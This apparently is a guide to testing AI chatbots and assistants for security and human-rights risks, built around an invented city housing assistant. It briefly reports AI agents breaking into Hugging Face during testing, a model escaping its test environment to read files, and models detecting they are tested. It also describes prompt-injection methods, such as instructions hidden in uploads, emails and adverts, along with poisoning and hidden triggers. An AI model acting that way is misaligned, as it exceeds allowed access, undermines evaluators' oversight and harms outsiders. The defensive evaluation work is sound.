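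When a safety filter blocks a request to Anthropic's Fable 5.1, the product can pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one of Anthropic's tests on coding tasks, 56.87% of prompt injection attempts against the product succeeded. Every success came from an answer by the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful injection, so testers who looked only at its answers would have reported a success rate of zero.

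A model's vulnerability also depends on how people use it. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that injection attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A supplier's good result for a coding tool is therefore weak evidence that an assistant that clicks through websites to help someone find a flat is secure.

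### Types of test

To measure how easily an attacker could poison the town's benefit-flagging system, testers can mislabel some past cases from one neighbourhood in a copy of the data, retrain the system and count how many more honest families from that neighbourhood it flags. This test does not show whether someone has already poisoned the system. To look for past tampering, the supplier needs records of who changed each case and a comparison of each neighbourhood's error rate with its rate under the previous version. For a chatbot that looks up information in documents, testers can add a false deadline to a copy of the documents and see whether it appears in the chatbot's answers. A hidden trigger can go undetected in all these checks because the testers do not know which input activates it.

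In adversarial testing, testers alter inputs until the system makes a mistake, and record how large a change it took. They might change a few pixels of an identity photograph, or reword a benefit claim without changing its facts. To test an AI assistant, they hide instructions in the emails and web pages it reads.

Privacy tests work best with invented records. The supplier can fine-tune a test copy of the model on chats that include made-up residents with unusual addresses, and testers can then try to extract those addresses. For details that an attacker could guess, such as a large city, testers should put the same questions to a copy trained without the records, to distinguish guesses from leaks. Furukawa and Oprea compared their results with the model before fine-tuning for the same reason.

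In red teaming, people or programs act as attackers and change their approach as they learn. Programs can make thousands of attempts, while people are better at noticing that an odd reply about a school could help a violent partner. The town could pair a security tester with a shelter worker, who would suggest what the partner might ask next.

### What a deployer can test with only an interface

A council that buys the chatbot may have nothing more than the public page and a few accounts. It can still do a good deal:

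- Put an invented address in one test account and try to obtain it from another.
- Hide instructions in a test advertisement and watch for messages to a test mailbox.
- Try to recover a test account using facts a former partner would know, and check whether an old phone stays logged in.
- Repeat the same attacks on different days and in the languages residents speak.
- Submit pairs of invented benefit claims that differ only in the neighbourhood.

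The council cannot inspect the training data this way. If the service hides word probabilities, the council also cannot run membership inference attacks that rely on them, so it has to ask the supplier for those results. It needs the supplier's written permission before it starts testing, because the contract or computer crime law may forbid the attacks, and other customers' data may be on the same servers.

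### Attack success over repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | After 20 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
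| 5% | 64% | 99% |

A company worried about bulk theft may accept an attack success rate of 1%, but that rate should not satisfy a resident hiding from her former partner, who can keep trying until an attack works.

Real attack attempts are often not independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The gap is probably because the average mixes easy and hard targets, and repetition helps little against the hard ones.

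Anthropic's browser test has the same pattern. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, or 2.64%. The test had 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one success. Only ten did, and nearly three in ten attempts in those scenarios worked. Someone whose situation resembles one of those ten faces a much higher risk than the 2.64% average.

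The formula can also underestimate the risk. An attacker who learns from each refusal will have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. Locking an account after five suspicious questions makes the risk lower than the formula predicts, unless the attacker can open another account. Testers should therefore measure success after a realistic number of attempts instead of calculating it from a single-attempt rate.

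### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose testers attack the chatbot 300 times and never succeed. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

The test cannot rule out a success rate of about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. When no attempt in a test succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

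The approximation assumes that attempts are independent, so it is less reliable for clustered results. None of the 1,100 browser attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on. The upper limit on the success rate is about 0.3% based on attempts and about 2.7% based on the 110 scenarios. Counting scenarios is safer because attempts within a scenario resemble each other. Either limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no attacks in a test of whether the model would cheat does not establish how the model would behave in other settings.

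### Measuring membership inference

An average score can be badly misleading for attacks that infer whose records were in the training data. In a hypothetical example, a clinic has trained a model on messages from 1,000 patients with HIV, and testers try two attacks, each on those messages and on 1,000 messages from other people.

The first attack is right 60% of the time for both groups. The second identifies 20 patients with no false alarms and guesses at random about everyone else, so it is right only 50.5% of the time. The second is still the greater threat to privacy, because it exposes 20 real patients with near certainty. An employer who used the first attack on 100 employees without HIV would wrongly flag about 40 of them and could hardly rely on the answer.

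For this reason, testers should report the true-positive rate (the share of training records that the attack identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of outside records that it wrongly flags). Ilić and colleagues reported it at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Even a false-positive rate of 1% can be too high. If a government checked 100,000 people, of whom 100 were in the data, it would wrongly flag about 1,000. A flagged person would probably not be a patient, but could still be harmed if the government acted on the result. Testers need many thousands of records from outside the data to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% with any precision.

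### Recent tests of defences against prompt injection

Test results depend heavily on which attacks are used. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in early 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, in simulated workplaces. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on one set of tasks and tried them on another. The best worked 81% of the time.

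Newer models resist known attacks much better, but adaptive attackers can still defeat them. Anthropic used an attacker program that the security testing company Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios as the test. Gray Swan later built a stronger version of the program. The table also includes the browser test, which used attacks that testers had developed against an older model.

| Anthropic's test | Attempts | Successes without extra safeguards | Successes with them |
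|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding, first attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 2.68% of attempts, 27 scenarios | 0.39%, 11 scenarios |
| Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 90.93%, 40 scenarios | 18.21%, 40 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87%, 38 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1, browser | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64%, 10 scenarios | None |

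The safeguards cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 by four fifths, but the attacker still succeeded in every scenario when given 200 attempts. The second result matters more for a resident with one persistent enemy. Anthropic regards this test as harsher than reality, because real attackers do not usually know the target system in advance, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That reasoning applies better to a stranger attacking a company's coding agent than to a former partner who can practise on a public chatbot from his own account.

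Gray Swan also runs a shared benchmark built from attacks devised in public competitions. In one competition, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts, and CAISI reports at least one success against each of the 13 models. On the 2026 benchmark, OpenAI estimates that attacks succeed within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports 1.0% for Fable 5.1. The two companies used nearly the same number of attacks, 1,810 and 1,804, but their safeguard settings may differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

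A benchmark score can also change even if the model stays the same. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, a July blog post by security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), quoted an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5. In September the rate was 4.8%, but by then Anthropic's results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and included answers from the older model that takes over blocked requests.

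Different tests can even rank the same models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the results of OpenAI's own indirect injection test, and Schneier's post has the results on Gray Swan's benchmark:

| Model | OpenAI's test, average success rate | Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
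| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

A council would choose Luna if it saw only OpenAI's test and Sol if it saw only the benchmark. Neither column gives the probability of a breach in ordinary use, which depends on how often anyone attacks. OpenAI's test became much less informative within weeks, because GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks. OpenAI has already retired two older injection tests on which recent models scored almost perfectly.

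### Tests of defences against data leaks

Evaluations of safeguards for private data are fewer and harder to compare. OpenAI tested agents in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and measured how often they disclosed data they should have kept private. The safeguard, a policy telling the agent when to ask the user for approval, reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's disclosure rate from 14.1% to 8.8%. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

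With the policy, Astra's overall rate of harmful outcomes fell from 3.4% to 3.0%, and unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. But the policy apparently did nothing for the people whose data the agent disclosed, which a buyer who looked only at the total would miss. The test covered accidents in difficult situations, so the rates could be higher with a deliberate attacker.

Furukawa and Oprea found that tools that remove personal details before fine-tuning can miss many of them. A supplier that relies on such a tool should report how many planted addresses the tool misses and how many of those an attacker can then extract from the model.

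### Acceptance criteria for attackers who adapt

Defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt to them. A fixed test is still useful as a minimum, since a system that falls to well-known attacks is not ready. But the criteria should also cover testers who can change their methods, and for grave harms they should not depend on the model refusing every time. For the housing chatbot, the town might require that:

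- testers obtain no resident's location in at least 300 attempts in each main language
- two testers who know the hidden instructions and filters obtain none in a week of trying
- the system releases no other resident's record even when testers replace the model with one that obeys the attacker.

The third criterion tests permissions instead of the model's judgement, and it may be the easiest way to establish strong protection. If the town wanted a former partner to have at most a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, the success rate per attempt would have to be below about 0.05%. To support that claim at 95% confidence, testers would need about 6,000 attempts without a success, and a new kind of attack could still invalidate the result. Testers don't need to run these attempts if the chatbot has no access to other residents' records.

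Permissions cannot prevent every attack, because the assistant needs access to a resident's own email to help her, and a hidden instruction in an advertisement can still reach that private information. For that attack, the town has to rely partly on tests of the model and its filters, along with limits on where the assistant can send messages.

### What a rights review adds to the test plan

CAISI recommends reporting results for each malicious task as well as the average. In its tests, the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate over five tasks was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25, but neither figure shows whether the attacks that worked were the dangerous ones. Anthropic says it checked by hand that every successful browser attack was in a "low-severity" scenario. Rights reviewers would want to know how Anthropic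 judged severity and whether it considered people other than the user.

The review should also break results down by the groups in the threat model. If testers have only 50 cases from one group and the system gets 90% right, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. With that margin, they could detect a large drop in accuracy but not a small one. They can collect more cases or report that they don't know whether there was a small drop, but they should not merge the group's results into the overall average.

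The same problem arises with languages. BSR notes that generative AI performs unevenly across languages, and Anthropic acknowledges that this is true of its own model's output. A filter that recognises a malicious request in English may miss it in Somali. If the town runs 300 attempts in English and only 20 in Somali, and none succeed, the upper limit on the success rate is about 1% for English but 14% for Somali. Machine-translating the English attacks is a cheap way to start, though a native speaker will know phrases and spellings that the translation misses.

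People who know the danger should help write the test scenarios. A security engineer might ask the chatbot for a resident's address, while a shelter worker may suggest that the attacker pose as the resident's sister, a school or a landlord returning a deposit. The threat model's safeguards for consulting residents apply here too, and nobody should have to recount her own experience to make a test more realistic.

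BSR also describes cumulative impacts, in which individually minor effects add up. In its example, a user asks a chatbot for harmless pieces of code and assembles them into a malicious program. A former partner could ask for a bus route one day and a school's closing time the next. Testers who score each reply separately would record only harmless answers, so they should also score what an attacker knows after the whole series.

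Test scenarios should also look like real use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. A resident called "Test User 1" living at "1 Example Street" could reveal that a scenario is a test.

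### Care for real data, testers and outsiders

A privacy test that succeeds on real records leaks them, so testers should use records of invented people wherever possible. If they come across a real person's data, they should stop, as Wiz's researchers did with DeepSeek's database, and record only enough to prove the flaw. Test logs need the same protection as the system's own data and a deletion date.

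Some tests require real records. For example, the supplier may have to check whether a model it has already trained on patients' messages reveals who the patients are. It can run this test on its own secure computers and give the council only the totals, leaving out any group so small that a total would identify someone.

Testers also need care, because a week spent playing a violent partner or reading replies about suicide may be distressing. They should know what the work involves, be free to refuse particular roles, and have breaks, fair pay and someone to talk to. Anthropic says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow its wellness standards for crowd workers. Those standards are in its contracts with the platforms, so readers of the System Card cannot tell what support the workers get.

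Testing an AI agent can also harm outsiders. OpenAI tightened its controls on evaluations after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. During external testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer restrictions, exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment. A town testing an assistant that sends email should connect it only to test mailboxes, so that a successful attack does not reach a real landlord.

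### Signs of a weak evaluation

| Sign | Why the result may mislead |
|---|---|
| The supplier tested only the model | The flaw may be in a filter, an account or a second model |
| It does not describe the attacker | A rate against a casual user may look like a rate against an expert |
| It made a single attempt at each attack | Responses vary, and real attackers can try again |
| It reports zero successes without the number of attempts | Zero in 20 and zero in 2,000 are very different results |
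| It used only old, published attacks | The developer may have trained the model to resist exactly those |
| It gives only an average | One group or one dangerous task may account for most of the failures |
| It tested only in English | Filters may work less well in other languages |
| It tested with safeguards that the customer's version lacks | The customer will get a different system |
| It chose the pass mark after seeing the results | Almost any result can pass |
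| It never tried the attacks on an unprotected system | The attacks may have failed because they were badly made |

Few reports will avoid every item, and a small supplier cannot copy Gray Swan's competitions, but it can still give the town the number of attempts and successes for each attack, language and affected group. If the supplier gives only a percentage and calls the chatbot "robust", the town should assume nobody has yet tested the chatbot against the former partner.

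## Ranking the findings by harm to people

Testing usually reveals more flaws than anyone can repair at once. Security teams rank them by a technical score. Human rights reviewers also have to work out how each flaw could harm particular people, which can produce a very different ranking.

### An invented city with three findings

The city in this example is invented, and so are its figures. Each year, 40,000 people apply to it for emergency housing and upload documents, which a language-model assistant reads. Of these applicants, 1,200 are survivors of violence with protected addresses. The supplier's model runs on the city's servers, under a contract that makes the city liable if someone copies it. Testers report three findings:

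- **(a) Leak.** An instruction hidden in an uploaded document can make the assistant reveal another applicant's address. The testers named a target each time and succeeded in 3 of 600 attempts.
- **(b) Outage.** An attacker could plausibly shut the assistant down for two days about once a year.
- **(c) Copied model.** An intruder with a stolen administrator's password could copy the supplier's model.

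The city can turn each finding into a ranked risk in five steps:

1. State what the attacker could do.
2. Name the people this would harm and the rights at stake.
3. Judge the severity for each group of people.
4. Estimate the likelihood as a range.
5. Rank the risk and write down the reasons.

One finding can create several risks. A leaked address is a breach of privacy for most applicants, but it threatens the life of a survivor whose former partner planted the instruction. Survivors make up only 3% of applicants, so an average would understate the risk to them. The city should instead rank each finding by the worst credible risk it creates.

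### What a CVSS score measures

Most security teams would start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. The 9.3 that EchoLeak received was a CVSS score. The system belongs to FIRST, an American non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, divides the analyst's judgements into four groups:

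- Base metrics describe features of the flaw that stay the same over time and for all users.
- Threat metrics reflect whether attackers are already using the flaw.
- Environmental metrics adapt the score to one organisation's systems.
- Supplemental metrics add context without changing the score.

An analyst who scored the leak would make roughly these base judgements:

| Base metric | Question for the analyst | Answer for the leak |
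|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close must the attacker be? | Anywhere with an internet connection |
| Attack complexity | Must the attacker get around built-in defences? | Yes, if a filter screens uploads |
| Attack requirements | Does success depend on conditions in the system? | Unclear, because the model's responses vary |
| Privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None, if anyone can open an account |
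| User interaction | Must another person do something? | No, the assistant reads every upload |
| Confidentiality | How serious is the disclosure? | Low or high |
| Integrity and availability | Can the attacker alter data or stop the service? | Probably not |

This list barely accounts for the 0.5% success rate. FIRST states that the attack complexity metric does not depend on how many attempts an attacker needs. The attack requirements metric does cover some attacks that succeed only occasionally, but FIRST's examples are conditions such as winning a race between two computer processes. A hidden instruction that works once in 200 attempts could therefore get the same score as one that works half the time.

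The confidentiality rating depends on whose loss the analyst considers. FIRST allows a high rating when even a limited disclosure has a "direct, serious impact", which would fit the leak of a survivor's address. But it calls for a low rating when the disclosure causes no direct, serious loss to the vulnerable system, and leaking one address does little harm to the city's software.

The environmental metrics allow for harm to people, though awkwardly. An organisation can rate the importance of confidentiality based partly on the effect on individuals such as its customers. But the default already equals the highest rating, so the city can only lower its score this way. A special "safety" value covers flaws that could predictably cause major injury or death. FIRST limits it to flaws that affect a system's integrity or availability, so a leak that led a man to his former partner's home would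 not qualify. An analyst might argue that the hidden instruction also damages the assistant's integrity, but that argument would not apply to a stolen password that exposed the same address.

FIRST lists the number of customers affected and threats to life among the factors outside the scope of CVSS, and suggests that organisations consider them separately. It also warns, in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), that a base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk.

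A buyer may see only a base score, because the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) provides base assessments for published flaws but no threat or environmental ones. In April 2026, NVD staff stopped trying to analyse every reported flaw fully because submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026). A flaw in one city's housing assistant may never get an entry.

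Other technical ratings account for more of the harm to people. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applied CVSS and OWASP's risk rating to attacks against language models. The OWASP rating also covers privacy violations and financial and reputational damage. Eight prompt injection attacks scored between 1.9, a medium rating, and 4.4, a critical one, and the study found that their effects on privacy and reputation mattered as well as their technical effects. Including privacy is an improvement, but the city still can't learn from the rating whether the person in the leaked record is hiding from someone.

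### The factors in a human rights ranking

The OECD has companies rank risks by scale, scope, irremediability and likelihood. The first three make up severity. In HUDERIA, the Council of Europe uses nearly the same variables under slightly different names:

| OECD factor | HUDERIA variable | An OECD example |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Scale | Someone uses AI to monitor a group's movements and daily habits in order to act against its members |
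| Scope | Scope, including how long the impact lasts | Data centres for AI use too much water in places where it is scarce |
| Irremediability | Reversibility | A chatbot recommends that a user harm themselves |
| Likelihood | Probability | Many reports describe people misusing similar systems |

As part of scope, the Council of Europe also considers exposure, the share of a group that an impact reaches. If an attacker stole 600 addresses, half of them survivors', the theft would expose 25% of the survivors but less than 1% of the other applicants. The total of 600 would not show this difference.

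Reversibility depends on the person as well as the harm. A survivor with savings and no children might move within a week, while another might have to give up her job and take three children out of school. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) argues that the Act's provision on adding new high-risk uses is too rigid because it never counts harm to rights as easily reversible, even though people can sometimes reverse it. For example, if the assistant wrongly delays an application for a day, the city can correct the record and backdate the claim.

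The vocabulary also varies between laws. *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) examines the approaches and terms used in assessments under the AI Act, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The city should therefore define its own terms in writing before comparing its ranking with a supplier's.

### The likelihood of a leak

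The testers' success rate was 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 1.5% (1.45% before rounding). Suppose that violent former partners make 40 hostile uploads a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.995^40 ≈ 0.18, or about 18% a year

The chance is about 4% at the low end of the interval and 44% at the high end. In its sample criteria, BSR sorts likelihood into five levels, the lowest three of which are 0–10%, 10–40% and 40–70%. The city's estimate spans all three, so the city should record the range. Recording only the second level would hide how little the test had established.

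### Two rankings of the same findings

The city first ranks the findings by what each would cost it, and then by how severely each would harm people:

| Rank | By cost to the city | By severity to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copied model: €2 million in damages to the supplier | Leak: danger of violence or death, which nobody can undo |
| 2 | Outage: €150,000 for overtime and temporary staff | Outage: about 220 people wait up to two days for help |
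| 3 | Leak: €20,000 to investigate and notify one person | Copied model: no direct harm to applicants |

When the findings are ranked by harm to people, the leak moves from last to first because it could lead to the victim's death. The city's estimate covers only one record and a few days of work. It includes nothing for a lawsuit because the victim is unlikely to bring one.

The outage stays second for different reasons. The city would have to pay staff to read documents by hand. About 220 people apply in any two days, and the ranking is based on the assumption that staff can take urgent cases by telephone. Most applicants would lose time, and the city could give them a room once the service returned. A few might spend a night in a car, which would be serious but less grave than a violent attack.

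The copied model drops from first to last because the loss is almost entirely commercial. The model in this example contains no applicants' data. The finding still belongs on the list because a thief could practise on the copy unnoticed and return with a better hidden instruction.

### Why severity can outweigh low likelihood

The outage is much more likely than the leak. If outages happen at random, once a year on average, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 63%, compared with 18% for a leak. The leak still ranks first, mainly because the city can make up for much of the harm from an outage afterwards, but can protect the survivor from a leak only by acting beforehand. The Council of Europe likewise treats the risk that delay will make a harm harder to reverse as a reason to prioritize it.

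*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that multiplying severity by probability can make a terrible but extremely improbable harm come out as a mild risk. Yet the Act treats some impacts on rights as unacceptable whatever their probability. The comparison with security flaws is helpful but inexact, because the Act's outright bans concern ways of using AI, and the city never intended the flaws.

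When ranking findings by severity, the city also needs a minimum standard of plausibility. Otherwise, someone with enough imagination could connect almost any flaw to a death, and a ranking that put every finding first would be useless. The city could give top priority only to grave harms that follow from an attack its testers have reproduced, or one that somebody has carried out against a similar system. The leak meets this standard because the testers caused it three times.

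The city should still monitor the risks it ranks low. The OECD expects a company facing both a rare, severe risk and a common, milder one to show that it is considering and monitoring both. After dealing with the most significant risks, the company should move on to the others.

### When the order changes

The ranking depends on facts that the city could have got wrong:

| Changed assumption | Effect on the ranking by severity |
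|---|---|
| There are 400 hostile uploads a year instead of 40 | The chance of a leak rises to about 87%, but the order stays the same |
| The assistant reveals a random applicant's address, whomever the attacker names | The chance of revealing a survivor's address falls to about 0.6% a year, and the leak may drop below the outage |
| The assistant cannot reach protected addresses | The leak drops below the outage |
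| The city has closed its telephone line, and the outage comes in freezing weather | The outage moves to first place, because many people could be in danger of dying outdoors |
| The supplier fine-tuned the model on applicants' files | The copied model moves above the outage, because a thief could try to extract addresses for as long as he liked |

The ranking would stay the same if attacks increased tenfold, but it would reverse if one telephone line were closed. The city would therefore learn more by checking who answers the telephone and where it stores the protected addresses than by paying for another 600 attempts to narrow the confidence interval. More attempts would still help it judge later whether a repair had worked.

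The random leak is the hardest finding to rank. It could still lead to someone's death, but only if the attacker happened to receive the right address and recognised it. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a 0.6% chance of receiving that address should outrank a likely outage. The city should record which view it took and why.

### The objection to scoring rights

Many human rights lawyers dislike the use of scores to rank harm to people. In their view, a right is something a person is owed, and no number of satisfied applicants can make up for violating one survivor's right to life. A score puts both on the same scale, so an official may be tempted to trade one against the other.

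In the invented city, 40 uploads a year at a success rate of 0.5% give an expected 0.2 leaks a year, while one outage delays about 220 people. An official ranking by expected harm would put the outage first if they considered one leaked address less bad than 1,100 delays. Given the confidence interval, that threshold could be anywhere from about 380 to 5,500 delays. The official has to decide how to weigh a woman's safety against other people's time, and a spreadsheet formula may already contain that weighting without anyone noticing.

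A second criticism is that scoring grids conceal value judgements. BSR's sample criteria have five levels for each factor, and a team could number them from 1 to 5. Possible scores for two of the findings are:

| Finding | Scope | Scale | Remediability | Likelihood | All four added | Severity total × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 22 |
| Outage | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 27 |

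Adding the scores ranks the leak first, while multiplying them ranks the outage first. BSR does not prescribe either formula. The outage gets a 5 for scope because it affects everyone who applies during those two days, but it would get a 1 if measured against the whole year's applicants. BSR's top level for scale requires irreversible harm, which the remediability score also measures, so adding the scores partly counts irreversibility twice.

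Official tools have similar problems. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* examines the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Tool, which gives AI systems a points score. On the most generous reading, effects on fundamental rights account for 20 of the 42 points for impact, and the overall raw index has 126 points. The form's designers set this weighting before any official filled it in.

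CVSS depends on judgement as well. According to the user guide, FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metrics into 270 sets and had experts compare the sets. It then ranked the sets with a method designed for rating chess players. Five members of a working group of more than 30 chose where "medium" ends and "high" begins, and FIRST averaged their choices. So the city would still be relying on value judgements if it went back to the technical score, though FIRST did publish how it made them.

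### Rules, separate scores and thresholds

The first reply to the critics is that ranking harms need not mean trading one off against another. Under the Guiding Principles, a company uses the ranking to decide which harm to deal with first, but it must still deal with the rest. Similarly, when a hospital treats the most badly injured patient first, the other patients still have a right to treatment.

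That reply is weaker when the city is deciding whether a risk is acceptable, because the city may then never address the risk. Some researchers nevertheless defend using numbers at this stage. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* argues that quantifying risk is compatible with protecting rights, because the Act aims for a sufficiently low risk to rights, balanced against the system's intended purpose. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) has the assessor first estimate the size of the risk from its likelihood and severity, then apply a separate balancing test.

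Balancing lets benefits offset harms, which is what the critics fear. The invented assistant may get thousands of people into housing sooner, and most of them are not survivors. One answer is for the city to set a threshold, so that neither saved money nor shorter queues can justify a credible danger to someone's life. But a strict threshold could mean longer queues, which might leave other survivors living with violent partners. It seems right to count that danger, because it threatens the same right, but not the savings.

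Another partial answer is to score each right separately. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* describes FRIAct, a method that combines a questionnaire with a matrix. To score each right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, an assessor rates the severity and probability of the impact on it. A good score for access to social assistance therefore cannot offset a bad one for privacy unless someone later adds the scores together. The assessor still has to put a number on each harm, so the method does not satisfy people who object to any scoring.

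The Council of Europe lets organisations choose between formulas, matrices and written rules. For a handful of findings, the city could do without numbers for severity altogether:

1. Put any plausible attack that could cause death, serious injury or other grave and irreversible harm in the top group, whatever its estimated likelihood.
2. Within that group, start with the harm that delay would make hardest to prevent or reverse.
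3. Use scope and likelihood to order findings that are otherwise similar.
4. Ignore the organisation's own costs and savings throughout.

These rules also contain value judgements, but a resident can read them and object. However, they sort findings only roughly, so an organisation with 500 findings may need scores to make a first selection. If it uses scores, someone should check every low-scoring finding that involves a group from the threat model.

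### Attackers without a stable probability

The 18% estimate assumes 40 uploads a year, each with the same chance of success. But attackers may well study the city's filters, and if somebody published a working instruction in an online forum, both the number of uploads and their chance of success could rise within a day. The chance of a leak is about 1% with 10 uploads a year and the success rate at the bottom of its confidence interval, and over 99% with 400 uploads and the rate at the top. That range is too wide to use for ranking the findings, and BSR acknowledges that calculating the probability of a human rights risk can be impossible.

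The city's evidence still supports the narrower claim that 40 independent attempts with methods like the testers' would have between about a 4% and 44% chance of producing a leak. One determined person could therefore feasibly carry out the attack, which is enough to place the leak in the top group.

The CVSS threat metric has three levels, depending on whether anyone has reported attacks, published a demonstration, or done neither. If an analyst has no reliable information, FIRST sets the score to the worst case, that attacks are already happening. The city could adopt the same default for grave harms and lower the estimate only when it has evidence. It should also review the ranking each time it repeats the tests.

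### Who takes part in the ranking

The OECD recommends involving stakeholders in decisions about priorities and publishing the reasons for them. The city could use FIRST's method of comparison and ask people familiar with the harms to compare them in pairs, which is easier than scoring each one out of five. Shelter staff might say whether a revealed street name is nearly as dangerous as a full address. People who have been homeless might say how two more nights without a room would affect them.

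The city should ask each group how severe each harm would be for its own members, and use the most severe well-supported answer for each finding. A simple vote would be a mistake because survivors make up only 1,200 of the 40,000 applicants, and the other 38,800 could honestly rank the outage first as the greater danger to them. Officials would still make the final decision and have to explain it.

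People who take part can also correct the officials' facts. The city ranked the outage second because applicants could call in an emergency. A man who sleeps in his car might point out that his phone has no credit, or that he waited three hours the last time he called. If others confirm this, the city has to reconsider how it ranked the outage.

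## Deciding what to fix, when to refuse, and how to repair harm

Testers have shown the invented city that a hidden instruction in an uploaded document can make its housing assistant reveal a survivor's address. If her former partner used that flaw, the city's obligations to her would depend partly on its own role in the harm. It might have to pay for her to move, or only press its supplier for a repair.

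### Cause, contribute or directly linked

The UN Guiding Principles sort an organisation's involvement in a harm into three categories. The OECD and BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) explain them in similar terms:

| Involvement | When it applies | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Its own acts or omissions are enough to produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and provide a remedy if it has happened |
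| Contribute | It enables or encourages someone else to do the harm, or its acts combine with theirs | Stop its contribution, use its influence to reduce the remaining risk, and remedy its share |
| Directly linked | A business relationship connects the harm to its operations, products or services | Use its influence over the business partner, and build more if it has too little |

The OECD does not count minor or trivial contributions. BSR treats the categories as a continuum and accepts that the line between contributing to harm and being linked to it is often blurred. A court deciding on damages would apply its own law. The UN wrote these categories for companies. A city is part of the state, so human rights law may require it to protect a survivor even if the city is only linked to the danger.

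In one OECD scenario, Company V trains a generative model on public data and on personal information that users typed into their prompts. It doesn't explain this properly to users, and it fails to stop private data from leaking through the model's outputs. The OECD concludes that Company V is causing the harm to privacy. This harm can happen without an attacker, because the company itself put the data where other users might receive it. The company's failure would be just as large if someone extracted the data on purpose.

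BSR describes a very different case, in which a developer offers a chatbot with robust protections and bad actors get around them to produce disinformation. BSR considers that developer only linked to the harm.

### When weak security becomes a contribution

Many attacks fall between these examples, because a criminal does the harm but poor security makes it easy. BSR counts failures to act as well as actions, and it considers the quality of a company's due diligence. A company that knew or should have known about a harm and did nothing may therefore have contributed to it.

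The OECD gives similar weight to what a company could foresee. In its scenario about worker-monitoring software, the seller contributes to the harm when it supplies the software to a customer that has a bad record, but not when a university obtains it for a study and then secretly monitors its own staff, because the seller had no reason to expect that.

Taken together, these examples suggest that weak security amounts to a contribution when the organisation could have foreseen the attack and reasonably prevented it, and when its failure made a substantial difference. The likely results are:

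| Situation | Probable category |
|---|---|
| A chat database has no password, and a stranger reads it | Cause of the privacy harm, and contributor to any threats the stranger makes |
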